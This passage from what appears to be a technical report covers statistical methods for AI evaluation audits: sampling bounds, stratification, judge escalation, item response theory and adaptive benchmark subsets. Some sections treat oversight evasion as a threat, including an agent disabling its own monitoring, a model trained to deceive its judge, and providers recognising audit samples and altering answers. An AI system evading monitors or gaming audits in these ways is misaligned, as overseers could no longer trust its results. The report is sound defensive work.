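Setting the failure probability to 0.05 gives a margin of error of t = √(2 ln 40 / n), which is 0.086 for 1,000 checks. If the mean residual in the sample is 0.02, the mean residual over all cases lies between −0.066 and 0.106 with 95% confidence. Halving the width of this interval takes four times as many checks.

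Hoeffding's inequality gives a wide interval because it uses nothing about the residuals except their range. For a pass/fail judge that is wrong on 5% of cases, an ordinary confidence interval from the same 1,000 checks would be about ±0.014. But the ordinary interval is unreliable when errors are rare, and its width is zero if the sample contains none. Empirical Bernstein bounds also use the observed spread but remain valid in small samples, and would give about ±0.04 here.

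An approximation can have a small mean residual and still make many errors, because errors in opposite directions cancel. If a judge wrongly passes 10% of cases and wrongly fails another 10%, its mean residual is zero, but 20% of its verdicts are wrong. An audit that relies on individual verdicts therefore needs a bound on the error rate.

### Why the average says little about the worst case

Suppose an approximation is accurate on 9,999 of 10,000 cases and badly wrong on one, perhaps the only transcript in which an agent disables its own monitoring. A random sample of 256 cases has a 256/10,000, or about 2.6%, chance of including that transcript, so the auditor would miss the error about 97.4% of the time. The error shifts the mean residual by at most 0.0001, so even a correct bound on the mean can fail to reveal it.

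With 256 random checks, the chance of finding at least one large error rises to 23% if there are ten, and reaches 95% only if there are about 115. So if the checks find no large errors, the auditor still can't rule out that there are about 115. If there is only one, the auditor would have to check 9,500 cases to have a 95% chance of finding it.

Random checks support a weaker statement about large errors. With 95% confidence, at most about 1% of all cases have a residual larger than the largest found in 300 random checks. This is useful if the audit can tolerate a few large errors, but the residuals in that 1% could be as large as the score's range allows.

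### What stratifying repairs

An auditor who suspects that errors concentrate in one group can sample that group more heavily. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 transcripts involve access to monitoring tools, and half of the 256 checks go to them. If the single bad transcript is among those 500, the chance of finding it rises from 2.6% to 128/500, or 26%. If it is elsewhere, the chance falls to 1.3%. Stratifying improves the search only to the extent that the auditor can guess where the errors are. For a small stratum that matters a great deal, checking every case may be better.

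Stratifying the sample also ensures that small groups appear in it and allows a separate bound for each group, but keeping those bounds tight takes many checks. If an auditor divides 300 checks equally among ten strata and finds no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate in any one stratum is 9.5%. For all ten bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, each must rise to about 16%.

*Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) shows that, for bounds that remain valid under continuous monitoring, combining separate bounds from J equal strata gives a bound on the overall average at least √J times as wide as one from a single pooled sample. Hoeffding's inequality gives a similar result for a fixed sample. With 1,000 checks, combining bounds from ten strata increases the width from 0.086 to 0.35. An auditor who needs only the overall average should therefore compute one pooled bound.

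The best division of the checks also changes if the report needs a bound for every stratum. Hait shows that, when all checks take the same amount of compute, the combined bound is narrowest if the checks are divided in proportion to Neyman's weights (share of cases times standard deviation) raised to the power 2/3. A stratum with an eighth of another's weight should then get a quarter as many checks, instead of an eighth.

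### What voids the bound

Checking only the highest-scoring cases is probably the most tempting mistake, because an auditor wants to confirm those cases anyway. If the 300 transcripts with the highest harm scores all turn out to be harmful, the auditor learns that the judge produces few false positives at the top of its range, but learns nothing about false negatives among the remaining 9,700.

An auditor can select some cases with higher probability than others if they reweight the results, as the corrected estimator does. *CELEUS* (2026) describes an evaluation method that checks uncertain cases more often. When the method was tested without the weights, its estimates stayed wrong by about 1 percentage point on two benchmarks and 2 points on a third throughout the evaluation.

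A deliberately chosen subset can still give a good estimate. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) estimates how closely a judge's scores correlate with human scores. The method draws 20 random subsets, selects the one on which the judge's correlation with other models is closest to its value on the full set, and has humans score only that subset. The average error was 18.7% lower than with a random subset. However, the method gives up unbiased estimation and provides no error bound, and it beat random selection in only 53.8% of trials. It suits a team developing a judge better than an auditor who must state the uncertainty of a result.

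Tuning the approximation on the validation sample also voids the bound. Suppose an auditor tries 20 judge prompts on the same 300 cases and keeps the one with the fewest errors. If every prompt has a true error rate of 1% and their errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one prompt makes no errors on the sample. The auditor would then report a rate below 1% for a judge that is no better than the others. The auditor can avoid this by testing the chosen prompt on a fresh sample, or by dividing the 5% risk among the 20 prompts, which doubles the bound to about 2%. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) presents another solution, in which analysts query the reserved data only through an algorithm that limits how much they can learn about it.

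The sampling plan can cause the same problem. Cer-Eval, an earlier method tested in *CELEUS*, uses the same checked cases to group the remaining cases and to calculate the interval. In a synthetic test, its 95% intervals missed the true value 16.1% of the time, when they should miss it at most 5% of the time.

Another mistake is to keep checking until the result looks good. As *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, an ordinary confidence interval's guarantee holds only if the number of checks is chosen in advance. If an auditor computes 95% intervals at ten evenly spaced points during sampling, the chance that at least one misses the true value is about 19%, and an auditor who can stop at any point may stop at that one.

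A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true value, so the auditor can stop sampling at any time. The construction in *CELEUS* resembles a betting game. For each possible value of the true average, an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets against that value, using only the results so far. If the value is correct, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The interval contains every value whose gambler hasn't yet reached $20.

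Allowing for early stopping increases the number of exact checks needed to reach a given interval width. On MMLU, *CELEUS* needed a median of 3,242 exact checks to reach an interval 5 points wide, even though it used a smaller model's predictions and targeted sampling. A simpler confidence sequence needed 8,144. An auditor who fixes the number in advance needs at most about 1,540 for an ordinary interval of that width, or 2,950 under Hoeffding's inequality. Early stopping saves checks mainly when the auditor can't tell beforehand how many the decision will take.

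Bayesian methods also allow flexible stopping, since their conclusions depend on the data and the prior but not on the reason for stopping. They still need cases that represent the full set. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) notes that Inspect, a framework for running evaluations, doesn't shuffle tasks by default. An auditor who stops early without turning on shuffling will have run only the first tasks in the file, which may be easier or harder than the rest.

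A bound also stops being valid when the model or the task changes, just as Landesberg and Narayan's correction failed on the system instructed to mislead users. A small new sample can reveal a serious problem, since 60 checks that find no errors are enough to bound the new error rate at 5%.

Random sampling gives no protection if the developer can predict or recognise the sample and answer it differently. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta tracked the keywords Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, then ran the same searches and deleted the ads the regulators would have found. The researchers also calculate that in an audit of 400 cases, split equally between two groups of people, changing two answers can hide a 1-percentage-point gap in how often the groups receive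 a favourable decision.

Hidden checks can expose such changes. If the auditor already knows the model's true answers to k of the n cases, and the developer changes m answers without knowing which cases those are, the chance of detection is about

$$1-\left(1-\frac{m}{n}\right)^k.$$

With 50 hidden checks, the auditor has about a 22% chance of catching at least one of the two changes. Hiding a 10-point gap takes at least 20 changes, which raises that chance to 92%. To make manipulation harder, Godinot and colleagues have the developer answer a much larger set of cases. The auditor then uses cryptography to retrieve some of the answers without revealing which ones, so the developer must change many more answers to be confident of passing whichever cases the auditor picks.

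*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) notes that manipulation is easier when a platform sees all the questions before answering any. Better access to the model may help more than asking more questions. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained detectors to tell whether a developer had reported a model's real answer or its answer to some other input. They used 1,500 small classifiers and varied the number of queries, the size of the detector and the access to the model's internal layers. Access made the most difference to detection, but the number of queries and the size of the detector mattered more for estimating a fairness gap when there was no manipulation.

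### Sending doubtful cases to a better judge

An auditor can accept only the verdicts that are likely to be right, instead of measuring a judge's error rate afterwards. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) gives such a rule for judges that choose the better of two answers. A low-cost judge gives a verdict and a confidence score. If the score is above a threshold, the system accepts the verdict. Otherwise, it passes the answers to a stronger judge. If even the strongest judge's confidence is too low, the system gives no verdict.

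The guarantee comes from how the rule sets the thresholds, using about 500 comparisons that humans have already judged. The rule starts with a very high threshold and counts how often the judge disagrees with the humans on the cases above it. From this count it calculates a 90% upper confidence bound on the true disagreement rate. It then lowers the threshold step by step as long as the bound stays within the limit. If 300 of the 500 cases are above the threshold and the limit is 15%, the bound stays within the limit only if there are at most about 36 disagreements, an observed rate of 12%. Trying many thresholds doesn't void the bound the way trying many prompts does, because the order of the thresholds is fixed in advance and the procedure stops at the first failure.

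The confidence score affects how many cases the system can judge. Jung and colleagues found that models were overconfident when asked to state a confidence level, and also when confidence was taken from the probability they assigned to their verdict. They instead prompted the judge several times, each time with different examples of human preferences, and averaged the resulting probabilities, which halved the calibration error for GPT-4.

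On Chatbot Arena, with a target of 85% agreement, the system gave verdicts on 63.2% of comparisons and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. GPT-4 handled 17.5% of the accepted cases, and Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 handled the rest. Choosing GPT-4's threshold from the observed disagreement rate, without allowing for sampling error, met the target only 54% of the time.

The savings depend on the settings. With five prompts per judge, the system cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every comparison. With one prompt it cost 34% less and still gave verdicts on 60.9% of cases. Lowering the target to 80% raised coverage to 77.6% and cut the cost by 78.5%.

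The guarantee assumes that the human-labelled cases are a random sample from the same source as the new cases. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation of this assumption by setting thresholds on answers from some chatbots and applying them to answers from others. The system still met its targets more than 90% of the time. These were all ordinary chatbots, so the test doesn't show whether the system would meet its targets on a model trained to deceive the judge.

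Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the average agreement on accepted cases. The permitted disagreements, up to 15% of those cases, could all concern one topic or one kind of harm, or all favour the same model. With 63.2% of cases accepted, an audit that sent the rest to human experts could still misstate the overall rate by up to 9.5 percentage points. An auditor who wants that rate should add random exact checks among the accepted cases and use the corrected estimator. The remaining cases may be difficult for experts too, since human annotators agreed with one another less often on them (82%, against 90% on the accepted cases).

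### Testing a cheaper evaluation against the full one

*Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation* (El Kady, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether running a whole evaluation with less compute leads to the same conclusions. It evaluates two Qwen models and one Gemma model on about 2,000 questions from each of two social bias benchmarks, BBQ, which is text only, and BBQ-V, which adds images. The exact check was the full set of questions, run one at a time at the models' standard 16-bit precision.

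They compared it with six alternatives. The first used larger batches, which process several questions at once. The second and third used quantisation, which stores the model's weights at lower precision, in 8-bit and 4-bit versions. The fourth ran fewer questions, and the last two combined half the questions with larger batches or with 8-bit precision. The table gives ranges over the six pairs of model and benchmark.

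| Change to the evaluation | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | GPU energy compared with the full evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | −0.35 to +0.25 | 0.22 to 1.15 times |
| 8-bit precision | −0.75 to +0.40 | 1.79 to 4.26 times |
| 4-bit precision | −7.05 to +1.10 | 0.83 to 1.14 times |
| Half the questions | −0.32 to +1.28 | 0.50 to 0.52 times |
| Half the questions, larger batches | −1.13 to +0.70 | 0.12 to 0.58 times |

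Larger batches changed the conclusions least. The 8-bit models gave nearly the same results but used more energy every time on this hardware and software. Speed was a poor predictor of energy use. In one setting, larger batches cut the running time by 23% but raised energy use by 15%.

Half the BBQ questions are ambiguous, meaning the text doesn't contain enough information to single out a person and the model should decline to guess. At 4-bit precision, the smaller Qwen model's accuracy fell by 4.5 points overall, with a 9.1-point drop on the ambiguous questions and little change on the others. Gemma showed the opposite pattern, losing 14.4 points on the questions with enough information and almost nothing on the ambiguous ones. An auditor who measured only the overall drop would not know whether the model had begun to guess from stereotypes or had become worse at using evidence.

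At 4-bit precision, Gemma's accuracy on BBQ fell by 7 points, but its bias score, which another model assigned after reading its reasoning, improved from 2.84 to 2.24. Gemma's accuracy lead over the smaller Qwen model shrank from 2.9 points to 0.3. Someone using the 4-bit results in place of the full 16-bit evaluation could conclude that Gemma was less biased than it is and hardly more accurate than Qwen. But if the developer plans to release the 4-bit version, that version is the right one to test, and the 16-bit run is the approximation.

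Running fewer questions gave the most predictable savings, because energy use fell almost exactly in proportion to the number of questions. El Kady and colleagues repeated the test with five subsets of half the questions and five of about an eighth. Accuracy, bias frequency and reasoning quality varied more between the smaller subsets in all 18 comparisons. For the larger Qwen model on BBQ-V, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.8 points across the half-size subsets and 2.9 across the smaller ones, although the average accuracy of the smaller subsets was within 0.4 points of the full result. The subsets overlapped, so independent ones would probably have varied more. An auditor runs only one subset, and at an eighth of the benchmark the result depends heavily on which questions it contains.

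## Choosing which test items to run

An auditor with enough compute to run only an eighth of a benchmark can use earlier results to choose the questions instead of picking them at random. Other models have usually taken the same test, and their answers show which questions separate strong models from weak ones. A question that every model gets right takes as much compute as any other but doesn't help distinguish between them.

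### Item response theory

Item response theory comes from educational and psychological testing. It describes each model by one number, its ability θ, and each test item by two. The difficulty b is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of passing the item, and the discrimination a is how sharply that chance rises with ability. In the two-parameter model, the chance of passing is

$$P(\theta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}.$$

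A statistician estimates all these numbers together from a table of which earlier models passed which items. The scale is usually set so that those models' abilities have a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. For multiple-choice tests, a third parameter can raise the bottom of the curve to allow for lucky guesses.

An item narrows down a model's ability most where the curve is steep. Fisher information measures this:

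$$I(\theta)=a^2\,P(\theta)\,\big(1-P(\theta)\big).$$

An item's information peaks at a²/4, where a is the item's discrimination, when its difficulty equals the model's ability. With a discrimination of 1.5, a matched item has information of 1.5² × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.56. If the item's difficulty is two units below the model's ability, the model passes it 95% of the time and the information falls to 0.10.

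Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. Forty matched items therefore give a standard error of about 0.21, a fifth of the standard deviation between models. Forty of the easy items give 0.50, and reaching 0.21 would take about 221 of them.

A matched item's information is proportional to the square of its discrimination, a, so an item with a discrimination of 0.5 provides only a ninth as much information as one with 1.5. Low discrimination can also be a sign of a faulty item. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) found that many low-discrimination items had the wrong answer marked as correct.

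### Fixed subsets and coarse-to-fine evaluation

The first methods for language models picked one small subset of questions and gave it to every model. Anchor Points, from 2023, grouped questions that earlier models tended to get right or wrong together, kept one question from each group and weighted it by the group's size. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, 1 to 30 examples were enough to rank 87 combinations of model and prompt on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) added item response theory and chose 100 questions to stand in for the 14,000 in MMLU. The estimated scores were off by less than 2 points on average.

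Flash-HELM, from the same period, instead varied the amount of testing, giving every model a small evaluation first and spending more compute only on the top candidates. The researchers had found that HELM, a suite of 42 test scenarios, produced nearly the same ranking with 100 to 200 times less compute. An auditor checking several models against a danger threshold could also start with small evaluations, then spend the extra compute on the models whose first results fall near the threshold.

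Developers still use fixed subsets. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a benchmark of how reliably models answer, used the two-parameter model to decide which fifth of its questions to publish. Its designers sorted 136 original questions by capability and difficulty, took the 20% with the highest discrimination in each group, and added three variants of each. The ranking of models on these 112 questions has a correlation of 0.97 with the ranking on all 544. (A rank correlation of 1 means that two rankings agree completely, and 0 means that they are unrelated.)

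### Adaptive testing

A fixed subset has to suit both weak and strong models, whereas an adaptive test chooses each item based on the model's earlier answers. It starts with a guess about the model's ability, usually 0, and picks the unused item that gives the most information at that ability. After each answer, it re-estimates the ability from all the answers so far and picks the next item. A model that keeps passing gets harder items until it begins to fail about half of them. The test ends when the budget runs out or the standard error is small enough.

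Hofmann and colleagues calibrated a test of this kind on 102 language models and tried it on partly trained versions of six others. On MMLU, it predicted a model's rank on a related benchmark better than a random sample with fifty times as many questions, and its results fluctuated less between stages of training. With 100 questions per benchmark, they fluctuated a fifth as much as those of tinyBenchmarks. Using the ability scale improved the predictions, and choosing items adaptively made the results steadier.

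Li, Tang and colleagues ran a larger test in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025), using results from more than 3,000 models. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning with 5,600 items, their adaptive test needed an average of 41. When they converted the estimated abilities back into accuracy, the average error was 2.0 points, compared with 2.4 for 100 random items. On WinoGrande, the error was 4.8 points with 70 adaptive items and 4.9 with 100 random ones. So the adaptive test mostly reduced the number of items rather than the error, and an error of nearly 5 points would be too large for many audits. Fixed subsets could do much worse. A subset of 58 HellaSwag items from a project called MetaBench was off by 11.5 points.

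Ability also differs from the benchmark score. Two models in the study both scored 83.3% on WinoGrande, but their abilities were estimated at 1.2 and 0.6 because one of them solved more of the hard questions. If the audit's exact check is the full benchmark score, the auditor has to convert ability back into accuracy and allow for the conversion error.

In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) applied adaptive testing to six safety benchmarks. They calibrated the items on some models and ranked ten others, repeating this with 70 to 100 random splits. The table shows how many items the adaptive test needed to reach a rank correlation of 0.90 with the full benchmark, and how well the same number of randomly chosen items did.

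| Benchmark | Items in full | Adaptive items | Rank correlation, adaptive | Rank correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

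Running six items out of 5,694 saves 99.9%, but random selection achieves most of that saving. On AIR-Bench, 38 random items reached a correlation of 0.93, which saves 99.3%. On SafetyBench, random selection reached 0.90 with about 556 items, while the adaptive test had not reached it after 3,000. Spagliardi and colleagues expected adaptive testing to help most on benchmarks whose items vary widely in discrimination, but this was only partly true. They recommend running the full benchmark for one-off evaluations, because calibrating the adaptive test requires first running many models on every item.

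These methods can also miss failures that matter for red-teaming. When choosing fixed subsets, Spagliardi and colleagues discarded items on which nearly all the earlier models behaved the same way, and Li and colleagues dropped questions that more than 95% of models answered correctly. Such items do little to help rank the earlier models, but a new model may comply with a request that every earlier model refused. A test built this way would omit that request and produce a false negative. An auditor can reduce this risk by also running a random sample of the discarded items.

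### Choosing whole benchmarks

An audit with dozens of benchmarks can apply the same idea one level up, by running a few of them and predicting the rest. Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, recommends choosing a set A that maximises

$$\sum_{j}\max_{i\in A} r_{ij},$$

where r_ij is the correlation between models' scores on benchmarks i and j, with negative values counted as zero. The sum is large when every benchmark j has at least one close substitute in A. On the 57 subjects of MMLU, five subjects chosen this way explained 92% of the variation in the other subjects' scores. Five random subjects explained 89%, so the choice made little difference.

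Selection made more difference when it took into account the number of questions in each subject, which ranges from 100 to 1,534 in MMLU. With a budget of 1% of all the questions, subjects chosen by their benefit per question explained 84% of the variation, compared with 37% for subjects chosen without regard to length.

The method needs enough past results to estimate the correlations. In a collection of 83 models and 49 benchmarks with two-thirds of the scores missing, no selection rule did significantly better than chance. The estimated correlations implied that one rule would explain 76% of the variation, but its predictions for new models were slightly worse than giving every model the average score. Smola also found that if a group of benchmarks was not used to make the selection, the chosen benchmarks predicted that group no better than randomly chosen ones did. An auditor who wants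 to skip some tests of a particular harm therefore has to include tests of that harm when making the selection.

When no past results exist, an auditor could choose datasets by comparing their contents. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (Gusev and Zaytsev, 2026) selected datasets by measurable features such as their size. Five of 112 datasets were enough to rank time-series classifiers with a correlation of 0.95, but on 30 datasets for recommender systems the selection was hardly better than chance.

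### Sampling by a small model's uncertainty

A small model can also show where the larger one's results are likely to vary. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, have a small "surrogate" model answer every question ten times. They put the questions on which all ten answers agree into one stratum and divide the rest into four equal strata, according to how much the answers differ in meaning. The number of questions that the larger model answers from stratum h is then

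$$m_h\propto N_h\Big(\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}+0.75\Big),$$

where N_h is the number of questions in the stratum and p_h is the average share of the surrogate's answers that match its most common one. This is Neyman's rule with the surrogate's inconsistency in place of the unknown standard deviation. The auditor weights the results by stratum size, so, as with the active rule, poor uncertainty estimates don't bias the result.

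The constant 0.75 keeps the allocation cautious. The square root is at most 0.5, so no stratum's sampling rate can be more than 1.67 times another's, apart from rounding. Liu and colleagues also tried a less cautious method, giving each question its own probability and weight, but the surrogate's overconfidence raised the variance so much that the method did no better than uniform sampling.

With 70 labelled answers, the stratified method reduced the mean squared error by up to 28%, which shrinks the typical error by 15%. It needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than uniform sampling to reach the same accuracy, or 22.9% fewer on average across four benchmarks. In one test, with GPT-5.4 Nano as the surrogate for GPT-5.4, it needed 22 graduate-level science questions instead of 30. A better allocation of labels would add little. In a closer study of one benchmark, the method's error was 83.7% of uniform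 sampling's, and allocating labels with perfect knowledge of the standard deviations would have lowered it only to 82.8%.

The savings are measured in labels and exclude the surrogate's compute. On MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, the surrogate must generate 120,320 answers to save 74 labels. This may be worthwhile when experts have to grade the answers. When a program can grade them, running the larger model on 74 more questions will often take less compute than running the surrogate.

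### Skipping scores that cancel out

Some audits compare two versions of a model, for example before and after safety training, and pay a judge to score their responses. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring What Matters*, identify scores that can't affect the comparison before anyone pays for them. For each distinct response u to a prompt, let A_u be the number of times the new version gave it minus the number of times the old version did. If each version responds n times and r(u) is the judge's score, the average improvement on the prompt is

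$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_u A_u\,r(u).$$

An auditor doesn't need to score a response with A_u = 0. Suppose the old version gives the responses X, X and Y, and the new one gives X, Y and Z. Then A is −1 for X, 0 for Y and 1 for Z, and the improvement is (r(Z) − r(X))/3. The comparison needs only two scores, whereas scoring each distinct response once would take three.

The saving doesn't reduce accuracy, because the result is the same as if everything were scored. No larger saving is possible without knowing something about the scores in advance, since changing the score of any response with a non-zero A_u changes the result. Calculating a standard error can require more scores. In the example, it depends on the difference within each pair of responses, so the auditor would also need the score for Y.

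Long responses rarely match word for word when two versions generate them independently. The researchers therefore reuse the old version's response for the new one with probability min(1, p_new/p_old), where p_new and p_old are the probabilities of that response under the new and old versions. Otherwise, they draw from the responses that are more likely under the new version than the old one. Each version still produces every response at its usual rate, but the two versions' responses match far more often.

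With this sampling, the method removed 55.8% of the scores left after deduplication for one small model and 90.1% for another. When the researchers compared checkpoints from reinforcement learning, the complete procedure used 46% to 51% less compute than independent sampling at the same precision. The procedure needs the probabilities of whole responses, which outside auditors often can't get. The saving disappears if the audit must report the old version's own score as well as the improvement, because every response then affects the result.

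### Subsets chosen on old models

Any selection based on past results assumes that new models will resemble old ones. In the worked example, if a fixed subset matches the earlier models and the new model is two units more able, the information per item falls from 0.56 to 0.10. An adaptive test can switch to harder items, but there may be few of them, and if no earlier model passed an item, there is little evidence of how hard it is.

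Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested 11 ways of estimating a benchmark score from at most 50 questions, on 19 benchmarks with at least 84 models each. When the old and new models came from the same random mix, nearly all the methods beat a simple average over random questions. One of the best and simplest methods took random questions and used a regression on the old models' results to predict the full score. It reduced the average error by 37%, compared with 30% for the most accurate tinyBenchmarks method. Choosing questions carefully mattered less than learning how results on a few questions relate to the full score.

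The researchers then used the weaker models to predict the performance of the stronger ones, as an auditor of a frontier model has to do. Most of the gains disappeared, and none of the established methods consistently beat the simple average. On ImageNet, a regression fitted to models with less than 80% accuracy still worked for similar models but was much less accurate for better ones.

The one method that kept an advantage was the corrected estimator with predictions from the old models' results as the approximate check. Its gains were modest and shrank as the new models outperformed the old ones by more.

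Errors have grown less when models are split by release date than when they are split by strength. Li and colleagues calibrated their adaptive test on models released before May 2024 and applied it to 322 later ones, using ARC, a set of science questions. At the strictest stopping rule, the average error in estimated ability rose from 0.084 to 0.126, and the error in estimated accuracy rose from 3.2 to 4.4 points. Later models aren't always stronger, so this is an easier test than predicting strong models from weak ones. Smola's selections of test items also remained useful for models released afterwards, though he leaves open how quickly they go out of date.

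Rankings from a subset of tests seem to stay accurate for longer than scores do. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) used the 132 oldest models to choose five of 14 benchmarks, which then ranked 55 newer models with a correlation of 0.989. But five random benchmarks already averaged about 0.97, so choosing them carefully helped only slightly.

### Rankings, scores and agent tasks

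A subset of test items can rank models correctly and still misstate their scores. Suppose four models solve 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% of a full benchmark, and 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% of an easier subset. The rank correlation is 1, but the subset overstates every score by 15 to 30 points. If the audit's danger threshold were 70% on the full benchmark, using the subset scores would wrongly place two models above it.

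*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* shows that using a regression to predict full scores from subset scores can be unreliable, even when the predicted ranking is accurate. The study covered eight agent benchmarks and several ways of separating old agents from new ones. It measured predictions with R², the share of the variation in full scores that they explain. With the best selection method for each benchmark, rank correlations stayed between 0.90 and 0.96, while R² ranged from 0.54 to 0.90. R² was 0.65 when the new agents used an unfamiliar scaffold (the software that manages an agent's tools and memory). On one web-browsing benchmark, R² fell below zero, meaning the predictions were worse than using the average score for every agent, although the rank correlation was still above 0.90.

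The study recommends ranking agents by running only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. The rank correlation averaged 0.94 and was never below 0.87. Running the same number of the hardest tasks gave a correlation of only 0.64, because most agents failed nearly all of them.

| Evaluation | Full size | Reduced size | Reduction | What it preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM, with Flash-HELM's approach | 42 scenarios | varies | 100 to 200 times less compute | Nearly the same ranking |
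| MMLU, Maia Polo and colleagues | 14,000 questions | 100 | 140 times | Scores, with an average error under 2 points |
| HellaSwag, Li and colleagues | 5,600 items | 41 | 137 times | Scores, with an average error of 2.0 points |
| AIR-Bench 2024, Spagliardi and colleagues | 5,694 items | 6 | 949 times | Ranking, correlation 0.91 |
| Seven agent benchmarks, *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* | 45 to 307 tasks | 15 to 95 | 1.8 to 3.3 times | Ranking, average correlation 0.94 |

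*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts the reduction at 2 to 3.5 times for agent benchmarks, against 100 to 200 times for static ones. Agent benchmarks are already small, and cutting 50 tasks a hundredfold would leave half a task. The average correlation between success on one task and success on another was also only 0.03 to 0.30, so a single task can't stand in for many others. Most of the benchmarks had results from fewer than 40 agents, usually with one run per task, which makes it harder to tell which tasks are informative.

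Setting up the 30–70% rule requires running about five to ten agents on the full benchmark, or closer to fifteen for stable results. The rule can fail if a benchmark has too few tasks of medium difficulty, as with SciCode, where only four of 65 tasks qualified. The study advises against using the rule to make claims about absolute capability, and recommends a new full run after a large jump in capability.

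In a safety audit, the tasks that the rule leaves out may matter most. A new dangerous capability is likely to show up first on tasks that almost every earlier agent failed. An auditor who skips them could rank a new model first without learning how far ahead it is.

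## Dividing runs between tasks and repeats, and when to stop

After choosing the tasks, an auditor has to decide how many times to run each. Results vary between runs, so repeating a task adds information, but so does running a new one.

Suppose the model solves task i with probability p_i. The between-task variance, σ_b², is the variance of p_i from one task to another. The within-task variance, σ_w², is the average of p_i(1 − p_i), the variance of a single pass/fail run around that task's own success rate. With N tasks and R runs of each, the variance of the average score is

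$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{NR}.$$

Adding tasks shrinks both terms of the variance, but adding repeats shrinks only the second. If the budget covers 200 runs, NR is 200 however the auditor divides them between N tasks and R repeats of each, so the variance is smallest when N is as large as possible.

A model that succeeds on half of all runs could have a between-task variance of 0.15 and a within-task variance of 0.10. One run on each of 200 tasks then gives a variance of 0.25/200 and a standard error of 0.035. Four runs on each of 50 tasks give a variance of 0.15/50 + 0.10/200 and a standard error of 0.059. With four runs per task, an auditor would need 140 tasks, or 560 runs, to get back to a standard error of 0.035.

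Unlimited repeats can cut the variance by at most a factor of 1 + σ_w²/σ_b², which is 1.67 in this example. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured this ceiling by running 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems. The median ceiling was 1.34, so unlimited repeats would narrow a typical model's confidence interval by only 14%. On about 80% of the problems, a model passed all five runs or failed all five, which left little for repeats to average out. The models ran at a low temperature, which makes word choice less random, so repeats may help more at higher temperatures.

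Agents add a third level because they can search for evidence several times and write several answers from the same evidence. *Agentic RAG Evaluation* (Ning, Li and Kong, 2026) compared two search methods on question-answering tasks, using about 34 million tokens for each of three designs.

| Questions | Series of searches per question | Answers per series | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
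| 446 | 2 | 1 | 1.03 |
| 298 | 3 | 1 | 1.18 |
| 174 | 2 | 5 | 1.54 |

Using more questions gave better results for the same number of tokens. When cost was measured in dollars, the 446-question design had no clear advantage over the 174-question one, because it needed more than twice as many searches and providers discount text they have recently processed.

### When repeats are worth the money

An auditor who has already run every task can only add repeats. Auditors are often in this position with agent benchmarks, where a single run can be very misleading. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, the same model scored 0.80 on one run of an expense-reimbursement task and 0.10 on another.

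How much repeats help depends on what the score is meant to describe. With 20 tasks and the variances above, going from one run per task to ten lowers the standard error from 0.112 to 0.089 if the score describes tasks of this kind in general. If it describes only the average over those 20 tasks, the between-task term disappears and the standard error falls from 0.071 to 0.022. For an audit that runs part of a benchmark and makes claims only about that benchmark, *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) multiplies the between-task term by the share of tasks left out, so running 200 of 250 tasks removes four-fifths of it.

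Treating all the runs as independent gives the wrong interval for either purpose. In the data Zhou and colleagues collected, such an interval was about half the correct width for new problems and twice the correct width for the 99 problems themselves.

Repeats also make sense when a new task costs much more than a run, as when experts have to write and check it. If a task costs c_task to prepare and c_run to run once, the best number of runs per task is

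$$R^*=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}\cdot\frac{c_{\text{task}}}{c_{\text{run}}}}.$$

Suppose preparing a task costs $240 and each run costs $10. If the variance is 0.15 between tasks and 0.10 between repeat runs of the same task, the best number of runs per task, R*, is √(0.667 × 24), or 4. A budget of $14,000 covers four runs on each of 50 tasks, with a standard error of 0.059, or one run on each of 56 tasks, with a standard error of 0.067.

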